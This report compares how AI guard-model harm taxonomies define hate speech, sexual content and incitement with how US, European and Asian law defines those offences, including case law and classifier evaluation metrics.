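# Encoding Incitement, Hate Speech and Obscenity in AI Guard Models Across Legal Systems

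## Guard models, harm categories and legal traditions

A guard model is a classifier that screens the prompts sent to an AI system and the system's responses. It checks each text against a list of harm categories, such as violent crime, hate or sexual content, and returns a result that other software can act on. Most guard models apply the same definition of each category everywhere, but speech laws differ between countries. Speech that US law protects can be a crime in Germany, India or Singapore, and sexual material that is legal for adults to read in one country can be obscene in another. Anyone who runs a guard model in several countries must therefore decide which definition of incitement, hate speech or obscenity it applies.

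### From request to verdict

Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, receives one block of text. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the block contains, in order, an instruction to check for unsafe content, a list of categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the conversation's last message. Each category has a code (S10 for hate, S12 for sexual content) and, if the developer wants, a description. The model outputs only the word "safe", or the word "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories on a second line.

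vLLM's *Qwen3Guard Gen*, a page of instructions for running a guard model from the Chinese Qwen family, gives the example of a user asking how to make a bomb. The guard responds with two lines, one giving the safety label as unsafe and the other the category as violent. A program must then parse this output. *Llama Guard*, by the company Mozilla.ai, documents such a program for the older Llama Guard 3. The program marks the text as invalid if the output contains the word "unsafe", and copies the category codes into a list. It returns no score, so the operator cannot tell a close call from an obvious one. Some guard models do have a middle label, "controversial", as *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, describes. The operator decides whether flagged text leads to a refusal, a warning or human review.

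A guard model can check a request or the answer to it, and the two checks can give very different results. Meta's instructions require developers to leave out the answer when the guard checks a request, but to include the request when it checks an answer, because the request supplies context. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 pairs of requests and answers from seven models and found that at least 93% of the answers to requests labelled malicious were safe. Only 8.5% of the requests got a harmful answer from any of the seven models. A guard that rejects every request that looks malicious will therefore mostly block exchanges that would have ended harmlessly.

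Guard models also differ in where their rules are stored. A fixed-category model learns its categories in training. A policy-conditioned model receives the rules as text with each input, so an operator can change them without retraining. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard families in the fixed group and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard in the policy-conditioned group. Llama Guard doesn't fit neatly in the fixed group, because its category descriptions also arrive with each input and Meta invites developers to rewrite them. But Meta trained the model on one particular list, and it may well follow a rewritten list less faithfully.

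That list, with its definitions, is a harm taxonomy. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry and academic consortium, describes a taxonomy as a way to group individual hazards into categories so that people can test for them systematically and discuss the results. The benchmark's designers tried to make the categories mutually exclusive, which is hard with speech. A call to burn down a mosque, for example, is hateful and also encourages a violent crime.

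A benchmark is a standard test built on such a taxonomy. The consortium's later version, *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), consists of written definitions and judging guidelines, a set of prompts, an evaluator that labels each answer as violating or not, a grading scale from Poor to Excellent, and the infrastructure to run the test. The evaluator is an ensemble of fine-tuned language models, with human checks on a small share of answers. AILuminate tests chatbots, but its evaluator performs the same task as a guard model. Version 1.0 treats all locales the same way, and Ghosh and colleagues leave regional requirements to later versions.

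Zhao and colleagues built BabelSafe by extracting rules from 17 regulatory documents in 13 jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own law on speech) and generating 51,000 test and training items from them. This is much closer to what an operator working in several countries needs. But the documents are regulations about AI, not criminal codes, so a good score on BabelSafe is weak evidence that a guard model can recognise the German or Indian offence of stirring up hatred.

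### Illegal, forbidden and offensive

The word "unsafe" covers illegal content, content that a company forbids and content that people find offensive. These categories overlap, but anyone building a guard model has to know which one the labels mark.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, distinguishes illegal content, meaning anything contrary to EU law or the law of a member state, from content that breaks a platform's own terms. Its definition of content moderation covers both, as Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. Platforms cited their own terms in 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

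The Commission's 99% figure counts the grounds that platforms give for removing content, so it doesn't show that 99% of the removed content was lawful. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that when content breaks both the law and the platform's rules, LinkedIn and Pinterest report it under their rules. Snapchat marked 28.9% of its terms-based actions as also involving illegal content. A team that trains a guard model on platform removals will therefore be training it on company policy decisions, an unknown share of which also involve illegal content.

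A government's allegation that content is illegal does not settle how a company will treat it. Meta, for example, applies the two standards in turn. According to its *How we assess reports of content violating local law*, staff first check a reported post against the company's own rules and remove it everywhere if it breaks them. Only a post that passes goes on to a legal and human rights review, and if Meta then acts on an ordinary post, it blocks it only in the country concerned. Meta's *Case studies* include a Saudi report from August 2026 about 183 accounts and pages. Meta removed 92 for breaking its rules and blocked the other 91 only in Saudi Arabia. The same month, Vietnam demanded that Meta restrict 100 pages and profiles, many of them critical of its government. None broke Meta's rules, and Meta temporarily restricted 23 in Vietnam and left the other 77 alone.

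Much offensive speech is not illegal. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020) had annotators check 425 German tweets, which an earlier project had labelled as abuse or insult, against the EU's criminal law standard. Under 1%, or about four tweets, were punishable. The annotators were laypeople who often disagreed about punishability, so the exact number is uncertain, but no plausible correction would make nearly all the tweets punishable.

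Researchers have long known about this confusion. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) criticised many studies for conflating hate speech with offensive language, and sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. *HatePRISM* (2025) still reported no consensus on a definition of hate speech among legislators, platforms and researchers. Company rules can have nothing to do with law or offence. *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (2025) notes, for example, that the Austrian newspaper Der Standard also moderates comments for relevance and spam.

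### How law is layered

What a country punishes depends on its constitution and court decisions as well as its statutes. A constitution, or a treaty with a similar role, usually protects expression and limits what the legislature may forbid. The statute defines the offence by its elements, the conditions that must all hold for conduct to count as the crime. Courts interpret the statute, and in some countries they can strike it down.

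Zufall and colleagues trace German law on incitement to hatred, for example, from international and EU rules down to national courts. A 1965 United Nations convention obliges its parties to punish incitement to racial discrimination, though several states, including the United States, made reservations. A 2008 EU framework decision obliges member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. Section 130 of the German Criminal Code implements that minimum and goes beyond it by protecting "sections of the population", which can include refugees. The framework decision leaves the meaning of "inciting hatred" to national courts. German courts require more than rejection or contempt. The statement must be capable of creating or intensifying a hostile attitude towards the group, and its author must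 intend this. All of these rules are subject to the right to free expression in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The court decisions matter a great deal in practice. Zufall and colleagues gave laypeople only the text of section 130 and asked which of 156 invented posts were punishable. The laypeople agreed with one another very little, while public prosecutors, who could draw on their training, agreed closely. A developer who pastes a statute into a guard model's instructions gives it roughly the same information the laypeople had.

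Countries also differ in how much weight they give each layer. In common law countries, such as the United Kingdom and many of its former colonies, the decisions of higher courts bind lower ones. Civil law countries rely more heavily on comprehensive codes. This contrast can easily be exaggerated. Peter Messitte, a US judge, stresses that American common law is also written law, with constitutions and legislation alongside judicial decisions, and the German example shows how much a code can depend on the courts.

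### The countries compared

The comparison covers the United States, five Asian countries (India, Japan, Singapore, Indonesia and China) and four European sources of law (the EU, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Court of Human Rights). The court, in Strasbourg, is separate from the EU and hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, which still binds the United Kingdom after Brexit.

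Asia has no single legal tradition comparable to a European or American one. India and Singapore, both former British colonies, have common law roots, although the US Federal Judicial Center lists Asia among the regions that mostly follow civil law. JuriGlobe, a research group that classifies the world's legal systems, describes India as a mixture of common, Muslim and customary law, and Indonesia as a mixture of civil, Muslim and customary law. Singapore's criminal code descends from the colonial Indian Penal Code. Japan adopted a German code and acquired common law features in its public law after the US occupation, according to the encyclopedia entry *Court Systems and Law*. According to the *Routledge Handbook of Asian Law*, comparative lawyers long classified Asian countries under European or American "legal families" because their laws had come through colonisation or, in Japan and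 Thailand, voluntary adoption.

Legal families are a poor guide to speech law. JuriGlobe classes China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea together as mixtures of civil and customary law, but one rule on political speech would not fit all four. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, so a free speech clause there has a different effect from one that an independent court can enforce. *The Comparative Constitutional Law of Freedom of Expression in Asia* (Stone, Chowdhury and Clark, 2023) examines Japan, Singapore, Malaysia and India and stresses that the wording and enforcement of the right vary greatly across Asia. A guard model with a single "Asia" setting would therefore be wrong for some countries in the region.

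### Five specimen posts

Abstract definitions are hard to compare, so the same five posts will come before each legal system.

| Post | Content |
|---|---|
| A | States that all members of a religion are criminals who should be expelled from the country, with no call to violence |
| B | States that a group will one day have to be dealt with by force |
| C | Denies that the Holocaust happened |
| D | Tells a sexually explicit story about consenting adults |
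| E | Mocks the founder of a religion |

Each post is close to a boundary that some legal system draws. Post A attacks people on the basis of a protected characteristic, which is a trait, such as race or religion, that a hate speech rule lists as a ground of protection, but it doesn't call for violence. Post B mentions force but gives no date, place or instruction. Post C makes a false claim about history and need not address any living person. Post D has no target. Post E ridicules a revered figure without mentioning the figure's followers, a distinction that is decisive under some laws, though others give it little weight.

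### Counting a guard model's errors

Suppose a guard model screens 200 posts, and a trusted set of labels marks 20 of them as violations.

| | Violation | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard flags it | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Guard passes it | 4 | 172 | 176 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Precision, the share of flagged posts that are violations, is 16/24, or 0.67. Recall, the share of violations that the guard flags, is 16/20, or 0.80. The false positive rate, the share of permitted posts that the guard wrongly flags, is 8/180, or about 0.04. Such errors are called over-flagging. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.73 in this example.

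Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 188/200, or 94%, but a guard that never flagged anything would score 90%. Wei and colleagues tested a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments and found that its accuracy was nearly 95%, though it caught only 33% of the toxic ones. Accuracy is similarly misleading in platforms' own reports. Trujillo and colleagues list Facebook's self-reported accuracy as 1.00, next to a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52.

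Precision and recall also correspond to the two sides of the legal conflict. Wei and colleagues treat each false positive, which lowers precision, as an interference with freedom of expression, and each false negative, which lowers recall, as a failure to protect people from discrimination. If a guard produces a score, raising the threshold for flagging usually raises precision and lowers recall. A guard that flags too much and one that flags too little can have the same F1, so F1 doesn't show which error is more common.

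All these figures depend on the test set. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page gives Llama Guard 3 a false positive rate of 2.8% on XSTest and 12.6% on OR-Bench, two tests that use harmless requests resembling harmful ones. The figures depend just as much on which country's law was used to label the examples. If the 20 violations were labelled under German law, relabelling under US law would change the table even if the guard's behaviour stayed the same.

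Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level of chance. The table can also be read as the work of two annotators, one who flagged 24 posts (12%) and one who flagged 20 (10%). They agree on 94% of the posts. If each had flagged posts at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 80.4%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.69. In the full dataset of Zufall and colleagues, two laypeople reached a kappa of 0.77 on which group a post was about and 0.33 on whether the post was punishable.

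## What the categories in existing guard models say

A team that adopts a guard model also adopts its harm taxonomy, and until someone rewrites the taxonomy's definitions, those definitions determine which posts count as violations. Almost every taxonomy includes hate and sexual content, but the definitions of both vary a good deal and are worded very differently from a criminal statute.

### Six lists side by side

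In AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues list 12 hazards, including violent crimes, hate and sexual content, and leave the detailed definitions to a separate assessment standard. Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories, which cover the same subjects plus abuse of code interpreters. It gives elections their own category, while AILuminate puts election advice under specialized advice. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page calls the 14 categories of Llama Guard 3 the MLCommons taxonomy, but Llama Guard 3 and MLCommons may define the same category differently.

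Google's ShieldGemma models screen for only four kinds of harm, according to Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024): sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety also has four categories. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, quote the definitions of both as part of an audit of 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks. They abridge some definitions, so the full Azure and ShieldGemma texts may contain lists of groups or exceptions that the audit leaves out. The Qwen3Guard wording comes from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), and the rest from the developer pages of Meta and OpenAI. In condensed form:

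| List | Hate | Violence | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Content hateful toward people on 11 named grounds; content that perpetuates negative stereotypes | Content that enables, encourages or excuses violent crimes | Depictions of nude adults; erotic descriptions; explicit sex acts |
| OpenAI | Content that expresses, incites or promotes hate on 8 named grounds, with a separate label if it includes violence or serious harm | Depictions of death, violence or injury | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services, except sex education and wellness |
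| Azure | Attacks or discriminatory language | Language about physical actions intended to hurt, damage or kill | Language about genitals, romantic relationships and sexual acts |
| ShieldGemma | Content that targets identity, or dehumanises or vilifies people on protected grounds | No separate category; "dangerous content" covers harm to oneself or others | References to sexual acts; other lewd content |
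| Qwen3Guard | No separate category; hate speech is one item under "unethical acts" | Instructions or advice for violence; depictions of violence | Any sexual imagery, references or descriptions featuring individuals |

Llama Guard 4 has two definitions for some categories. The table gives the text that Meta suggests for the model's instructions. The model card, which NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* reproduces, instead describes hate as responses that "demean or dehumanize" people, and sexual content only as responses that "contain erotica". The card also uses "endorse" where the suggested instructions use "excuses". This changes the meaning, because a defence lawyer may excuse a killing without endorsing it.

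None of the five lists in the table has a category for incitement. Llama Guard comes closest, with the word "encourages". OpenAI's violence category covers depictions of violence, and its example is a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 out of 1. A call to attack someone would more likely fall under OpenAI's labels for threatening harassment or threatening hate. Qwen3Guard's violence category covers instructions and depictions, so a call to violence that contains neither would have to count as a "threat" or "extremism", two of the many items under unethical acts.

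### Elements of an offence that the lists leave out

Criminal laws on speech usually set conditions beyond the words used. The EU framework decision, for instance, covers only public incitement, and German courts require both an intent to stir up hostility and a statement capable of doing so. The guard models' category lists include hardly any of these conditions.

The reason is partly technical. A guard model receives little besides a text, so its categories describe texts. Egal and Taskin sorted 174 categories by what each definition describes. They found that 104 concern a model's output, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's own situation, while 30 were too vague to sort. Their audit covers five of the six lists compared here, all but Qwen3Guard's, and 46 of the 47 categories in those lists concern output. The exception is OpenAI's label for people who say they intend to harm themselves.

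Some of this sorting is debatable. Egal and Taskin count ShieldGemma's rules as rules about output, even though the rules concern what a prompt may "contain or seek". They also had a different aim, which was to find a category for children who reveal that someone is hurting them (they found none). But however the categories are sorted, none requires that the speaker meant to stir up hatred. Anthropic's usage policy, by contrast, lists what customers must not do. All 14 of its categories concern intent because the policy, like a law, applies to people.

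The audit also shows that some lists don't define their categories. WildGuard, a widely used open guard model, and Safe-Child-LLM, a child safety benchmark, each publish only 13 category names. A developer who starts from WildGuard's "Toxic Language / Hate Speech" category has to guess the rule from the heading and some labelled data.

The hate definitions in the table also omit publicity and likelihood of harm. Publicity can matter even though a chatbot's answer has one reader, because a user who asks for a hateful leaflet can print a thousand copies. The user can also delete it, and the guard model can't detect which will happen.

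Meta and OpenAI define protected groups by closed lists of characteristics. OpenAI names race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability and caste. Meta's list is similar but adds colour, gender identity and serious disease. Both lists go beyond the EU framework decision, which does not cover sex, sexual orientation or disability. Neither names refugees, whom German law can protect as a section of the population.

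The closed lists of protected grounds exclude less content than they seem to. OpenAI classes hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, as harassment, which covers any target, so a post about them should still be flagged under a different label. Meta's sentence about negative stereotypes mentions no grounds, so taken literally it also covers jokes that stereotype lawyers.

### Whose rules are these?

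The lists also forbid much content that many legal systems allow. Llama Guard's hate category covers demeaning speech that US law protects, and its sexual category covers any erotica, with no exception for literary merit or adult readers.

OpenAI's training data illustrates how low the threshold for hate can be. To stop its classifier from reacting to the mere mention of a group, OpenAI generated sentences calling some subject selfish, foolish or narrow-minded, according to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). A sentence counted as hateful if its subject was a demographic group and as safe if its subject was a random object, such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 such examples to an earlier model's training data raised its average precision-recall score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. But the examples also taught the model to classify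 "Latinos are selfish" as hate, although that sentence falls well short of the German standard.

Read literally, three of the lists sort the specimen posts as follows, though the trained models may behave differently.

| Post | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: calls a religion's members criminals who should be expelled | Hate | Hate | Unethical acts |
| B: says a group will have to be dealt with by force | Violent crimes, if it encourages or excuses violence; perhaps hate | Threatening hate or threatening harassment, depending on the group | Unethical acts, as a threat |
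| C: denies the Holocaust | Hate, if denial counts as hateful toward Jews; otherwise nothing | Hate, on the same condition | Politically sensitive topics, if deliberate |
| D: explicit story about consenting adults | Sexual content | Sexual, if meant to arouse | Sexual content |
| E: mocks a religion's founder | Probably nothing, since the target is not the believers | Possibly harassment | Unethical acts, as offensive language |

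For hate and sexual content, these lists seem to follow company norms rather than any country's law. The definitions cite no statute and are the same in every country. Post C is good evidence of this, because a list drawn from German law would surely name Holocaust denial, and neither Meta's nor OpenAI's does. The Qwen Team groups hate speech with "other behaviors that while not illegal are still considered unethical", which is wrong for Germany. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

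The inference is weaker for other categories. Llama Guard's examples of violent crime begin with "unlawful violence", and OpenAI has a category for "illicit" acts. Both depend on some country's law without naming the country. Meta defines defamation as a verifiable falsehood likely to injure a living person's reputation, which looks a lot like a simplified civil claim.

Singapore provides a counterexample. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, a safety benchmark in Singlish (Singapore's English-based creole), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Its labelling instructions protect eight traits. Race, religion, descent and place of birth come from Article 12 of Singapore's Constitution, and age, gender, marital status with family responsibilities, and disability come from national guidelines on fair employment. Neither source includes sexuality, so an anti-gay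 slur counts as an insult rather than hate, whereas Llama Guard and OpenAI would class it as hate. Contempt for old people counts as hate in RabakBench but would not under Llama Guard's or OpenAI's categories, which don't list age.

A taxonomy can draw on national law, as Chua and colleagues' does. But they took its list of traits from Singapore's equality clause and hiring guidelines, neither of which defines a speech offence, and they wrote the definition of hate themselves.

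### Political topics and the "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard's category for politically sensitive topics is narrower than its name implies. It covers only the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, when this risks deceiving the public or causing social harm. This is the most statute-like definition in any of the lists, with conditions on intent, falsity and risk. Chinese regulation may have influenced it, though the Qwen Team cites none.

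In practice, Qwen3Guard seems to flag more than the definition covers. *TWGuard* (2026), a paper on a Taiwanese guard model, reports that Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 safe local prompts, a false positive rate of 3.9%. Eighteen of them involved politics, and many were general discussions of public figures with no sign of manipulation. The sample is small, and the count doesn't show which category Qwen3Guard assigned. The TWGuard team also decided which prompts were safe, reasoning that such talk is ordinary civic discourse in Taiwan, though sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places.

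The "controversial" label looks like a natural home for legal disagreement. The Qwen Team defines it as content whose harmfulness may depend on context or be "subject to disagreement across different applications". Few training examples fitted that description, so the team manufactured them:

1. It split the training data into two halves.
2. On each half it trained two models, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one became strict and the other permissive. (The report gives contradictory accounts of which mix produced which, but the method only needs the two to differ.)
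3. Each pair of models then labelled the other half of the data.
4. Where the strict and permissive models disagreed, the example became "controversial".

A larger model then helped to clean up the labels. Nobody compared laws at any point. The label marks texts near the boundary of one company's policy, and there is no particular reason to expect these to include texts that are criminal in Berlin and protected in Boston. For example, Holocaust denial would have stayed "unsafe" if every model in the procedure had rated it unsafe.

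The "controversial" label lets an operator adjust the guard's overall strictness without retraining it. Strict mode treats controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe. On the benchmark that OpenAI released with its moderation work, the largest Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 0.69 in strict mode and 0.81 in loose mode. On Aegis, a safety dataset from NVIDIA, strict mode scores higher, at 0.91 compared with 0.76 for loose mode. The people who labelled the two benchmarks evidently used different thresholds for calling a text unsafe.

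The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives a headline average of 0.90 over seven English prompt benchmarks, using whichever of the model's two modes scored higher on each. An operator can't choose modes this way, because they don't know in advance which benchmark a user's prompts will resemble. If either mode is used throughout, the report's figures average about 0.86, slightly below the 0.87 of PolyGuard-Qwen, another guard model.

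A single strict-or-loose switch also can't represent a country that is strict about hate speech but relaxed about sexual content. An operator could partly solve this by combining the label with the category, for example by blocking controversial texts only when they are sexual. This doesn't work for hate speech, because Qwen3Guard puts it in the same category as insults, stereotypes and defamation.

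### Translating one list into another

Anyone who compares guard models, or trains one on several datasets, has to translate between taxonomies. The Singapore government's technology agency has published its translations in unusual detail. Chua and colleagues mapped the categories of other guard models and moderation services onto RabakBench's six. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, did the same for several benchmarks when they tested a guard model of their own. Some of the results:

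| Original category | Category after translation |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard: unethical acts | Milder hate, insults and socially unacceptable misconduct |
| Qwen3Guard: politically sensitive topics | None |
| Llama Guard 4: defamation | Insults |
| Azure: hate | Insults or hate |
| BeaverTails: hate speech, offensive language | Insults |
| BeaverTails: controversial topics, politics | Socially unacceptable misconduct |
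| BeaverTails: violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | Violence |
| SORRY-Bench: threatening words | Socially unacceptable misconduct |
| SORRY-Bench: extremist content promotion | None |

BeaverTails and SORRY-Bench are public safety datasets. Each translation of their categories is defensible on its own, but together the translations remove most of the distinctions that a speech law depends on. They merge incitement into violence and drop the promotion of extremism. Hate speech from BeaverTails becomes mere insult because the annotators put it in the same category as offensive language, and the two cannot be separated without rereading the texts.

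RabakBench divides hate into two levels of severity, derogatory generalisations and explicit calls for harm, and gives "Kick all Chinese out" as an example of the second. Post A, which demands expulsion, would probably also fall under the second level. Qwen3Guard's categories map only to the first, so it has no score for explicit calls for harm, the kind of hate that most resembles a crime.

Mismatched category lists can also make a guard model appear to perform badly. Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of about 0.03 on Singlish insults, but it has no category for insults, and the score depends on how often it reports defamation.

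Chua and colleagues acknowledge that some imprecision is unavoidable. They mainly report whether a guard model flagged a text under any of the mapped categories, which is a cruder measure but fairer for ranking models. It also counts a guard as correct when it flags an anti-gay slur as hate and the benchmark's label is insult. That is harmless if every flag leads to the same refusal, but an operator who applies different rules to hate and insults in different countries needs the correct category.

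A more detailed list of categories might reduce the damage. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a newer open guard model, says earlier open guards have roughly 9 to 14 flat categories and describes a taxonomy with 2,940 subcategories. Its developers also warn that collected datasets often reflect the labelling policy of whoever made them. Finer categories help only where their boundaries fall near the legal ones, and they can't supply information the original annotators never recorded, such as whether a post was public.

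## Incitement to violence and lawbreaking in US, European and Asian law

None of the guard models' lists has a category for incitement, so a developer who adds one must choose a legal test for it. All the countries compared here punish some calls to violence or lawbreaking. They disagree about how close the speech must come to an actual crime, what the speaker must intend, and even whether violence has to be involved. (Incitement to hatred is a separate family of offences, which don't require a call to do anything.)

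### United States

The American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader invited a television reporter to film a rally on an Ohio farm. Hooded men, some of them armed, burned a cross. The leader said that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people, some "revengeance" might have to be taken. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, and he received a sentence of one to ten years. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. A state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speech meets three conditions:

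1. The speaker directs it to inciting or producing lawless action (intent).
2. The lawless action is imminent.
3. The speech is likely to incite or produce that action.

The Court never applied these elements to the Klan leader's words. It struck down the Ohio law because neither the statute nor the judge's instructions to the jury distinguished advocacy from incitement. A commentary on the case, also titled *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, attributes the protection to the speech's conditional wording, which did not urge anyone to use violence immediately. That explanation is probably right, but the opinion does not give it. *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) is better authority on vague timing. A protester had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later" or "again", and the Court held that this was at worst advocacy of illegal action at some indefinite future time.

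Brandenburg limits what legislatures may punish but doesn't create a crime, so a prosecutor still needs a statute, such as one against soliciting a violent crime.

Threats have a lower bar. Between 2014 and 2016 a man sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and several envisaged harm to her. His case led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), under which a punishable "true threat" has two elements:

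1. The statement is a serious expression that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence.
2. The speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take it as threatening violence (recklessness).

The Court set aside the state appeal court's judgment because Colorado had asked only how a reasonable person would read the messages. It explained that incitement requires intent, while a threat requires only recklessness, because strong political advocacy often comes within "a hair's-breadth" of incitement and needs the extra protection. The Court saw no comparable need with threats. Justice Sotomayor warned in a separate opinion that without enough protection for unintended threats, a student could go to prison for sending a classmate violent song lyrics.

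### Europe

European law on incitement to terrorism has no imminence requirement. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2017/541* (2017) obliges member states to punish "public provocation to commit a terrorist offence", which Article 5 defines by these elements:

1. A person makes a message available to the public, online or offline.
2. The person intends to incite a listed crime, such as an attack on someone's life, hostage-taking or the seizure of an aircraft.
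3. The message advocates terrorist offences, directly or indirectly, for example by glorifying terrorist acts.
4. It thereby causes a danger that someone may commit such an offence.

The crimes listed in the directive count as terrorism only if the aim is to seriously intimidate a population, unduly compel a government or international organisation to act or refrain from acting, or seriously destabilise the basic structures of a country or international organisation. A message can be an offence even if no attack follows, and prosecutors don't have to link it to a specific planned attack. When deciding whether a message creates a danger, courts should consider who wrote it, who received it, its context, and how significant and credible the danger is. According to its preamble, the directive does not cover radical or controversial views expressed in public debate on sensitive political questions.

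The directive sets a minimum, which each state puts into its own law. Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom did not take part in its adoption. The lower house of Ireland's parliament has since passed the *Criminal Justice (Terrorist Offences) (Amendment) Bill 2025*, which has a section on public provocation, and the revised text of Ireland's *Criminal Justice (Terrorist Offences) Act 2005* now reproduces the directive.

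Calls for ordinary violence fall under other national laws. Section 111 of the German Criminal Code, for example, punishes anyone who publicly calls for an unlawful act, even if nobody acts on the call. The call must at least make clear what kind of crime the speaker wants.

The UK offence of encouraging terrorism is broader than the EU's. Section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* has three elements:

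1. A person publishes a statement, or causes someone else to publish it.
2. A reasonable person would be likely to understand it as directly or indirectly encouraging members of the public to commit, prepare or instigate terrorism.
3. The publisher intends this encouragement or is reckless about it.

Under the UK's Terrorism Act 2006, glorifying terrorism counts as indirect encouragement if the public could reasonably infer that they should copy the conduct in present circumstances. According to the act's explanatory notes, Parliament created the offence to implement a Council of Europe convention on public provocation. But the British version omits the convention's requirement that the statement create a danger of a terrorist offence. The statement need not have encouraged anyone or concerned a particular attack. Since 2019 courts have asked how a "reasonable person" would understand the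 statement, instead of how its actual audience would. A publisher who did not intend to encourage terrorism has a defence if the statement clearly did not express their own views, which protects much news reporting. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

Prosecutors use the offence against social media posts. In September 2026 a Manchester man with a 2022 conviction for the same offence was jailed for three and a half years for posting pro-Islamic State material and encouraging users to join a terrorist group, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for encouragement of terrorism in Manchester* (2026). The law may change, because the government has commissioned the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation to review it. The *Terms of Reference* (2026) for the *Independent Review of Section 1 Terrorism Act 2006* cover the thresholds for prosecution, the offence's use online and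 any need for new legislation. In November the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026) announced the appointment of a new reviewer.

### How Strasbourg weighs context

The European Court of Human Rights reviews what states have done, so its test differs in kind from a criminal offence. Under Article 10 of the European Convention, a state that punishes speech must show three things:

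1. A law provided for the punishment.
2. The punishment served a legitimate aim, such as public safety.
3. It was "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it met a pressing social need and was proportionate.

In *Zana v. Turkey* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights considered a two-sentence statement by a former mayor of Diyarbakır, the most important city in Turkey's Kurdish south-east. He told journalists that he supported the "national liberation movement" of the PKK, an armed Kurdish group, but not massacres, and that anyone can make mistakes and the PKK killed women and children by mistake. A Turkish court sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The statement did not call on anyone to do anything, and the Strasbourg judges found it contradictory and ambiguous. They still accepted the conviction because a well-known politician had made the statement in a major national newspaper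 while PKK militants were killing civilians, and it was likely to make an explosive situation worse. The court might well have reached the opposite result if an unknown student had said the same thing in a quiet year.

Turkey convicted a magazine owner of spreading separatist propaganda after his magazine printed two readers' letters about the Kurdish conflict. In *Sürek v. Turkey (No. 1)* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights found that the conviction did not violate Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. Law and Pluralism's *Sürek v. Turkey (No. 1)*, a university summary, describes the letters as glorification of violence that falls far outside Article 10's protection.

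The judges were divided. Judge Palm objected that the majority gave too much weight to vehement language and too little to the setting and likely impact, according to Law and Pluralism's *Partly dissenting opinion of Judge Palm*. Three other judges would have allowed punishment only for direct provocation to serious crimes, according to the summary of their joint dissent. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, had earlier found no violation by a close vote of 19 to 13, according to the judgment published by BAILII. If experienced judges split over two letters, a guard model's training labels for similar texts will be unreliable.

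States have some discretion over which speech to punish, which the European Court of Human Rights calls a margin of appreciation, and many punish less than the European Convention on Human Rights permits. A ruling that Turkey was allowed to punish a statement therefore doesn't make the statement illegal in France or the UK.

### India, China and Japan

India's Supreme Court also separates advocacy from incitement, but it lets the state punish more speech than the US Supreme Court does. In *Kedar Nath Singh v. State of Bihar* (1962), it upheld the colonial sedition offence by confining it to acts intended, or tending, to create public disorder or incite violence. A tendency to cause disorder is a much weaker test than *Brandenburg*'s requirement of imminent and likely lawbreaking. The defendant had spoken of a coming revolution whose flames would reduce capitalists, landlords and Congress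 party leaders to ashes. The Court dismissed his appeal, though *Brandenburg* would very likely have protected the speech.

In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), India's Supreme Court distinguished discussion, advocacy and incitement, and held that the state may restrict speech only when it reaches incitement. The Court struck down a law that banned "grossly offensive" online messages without making this distinction.

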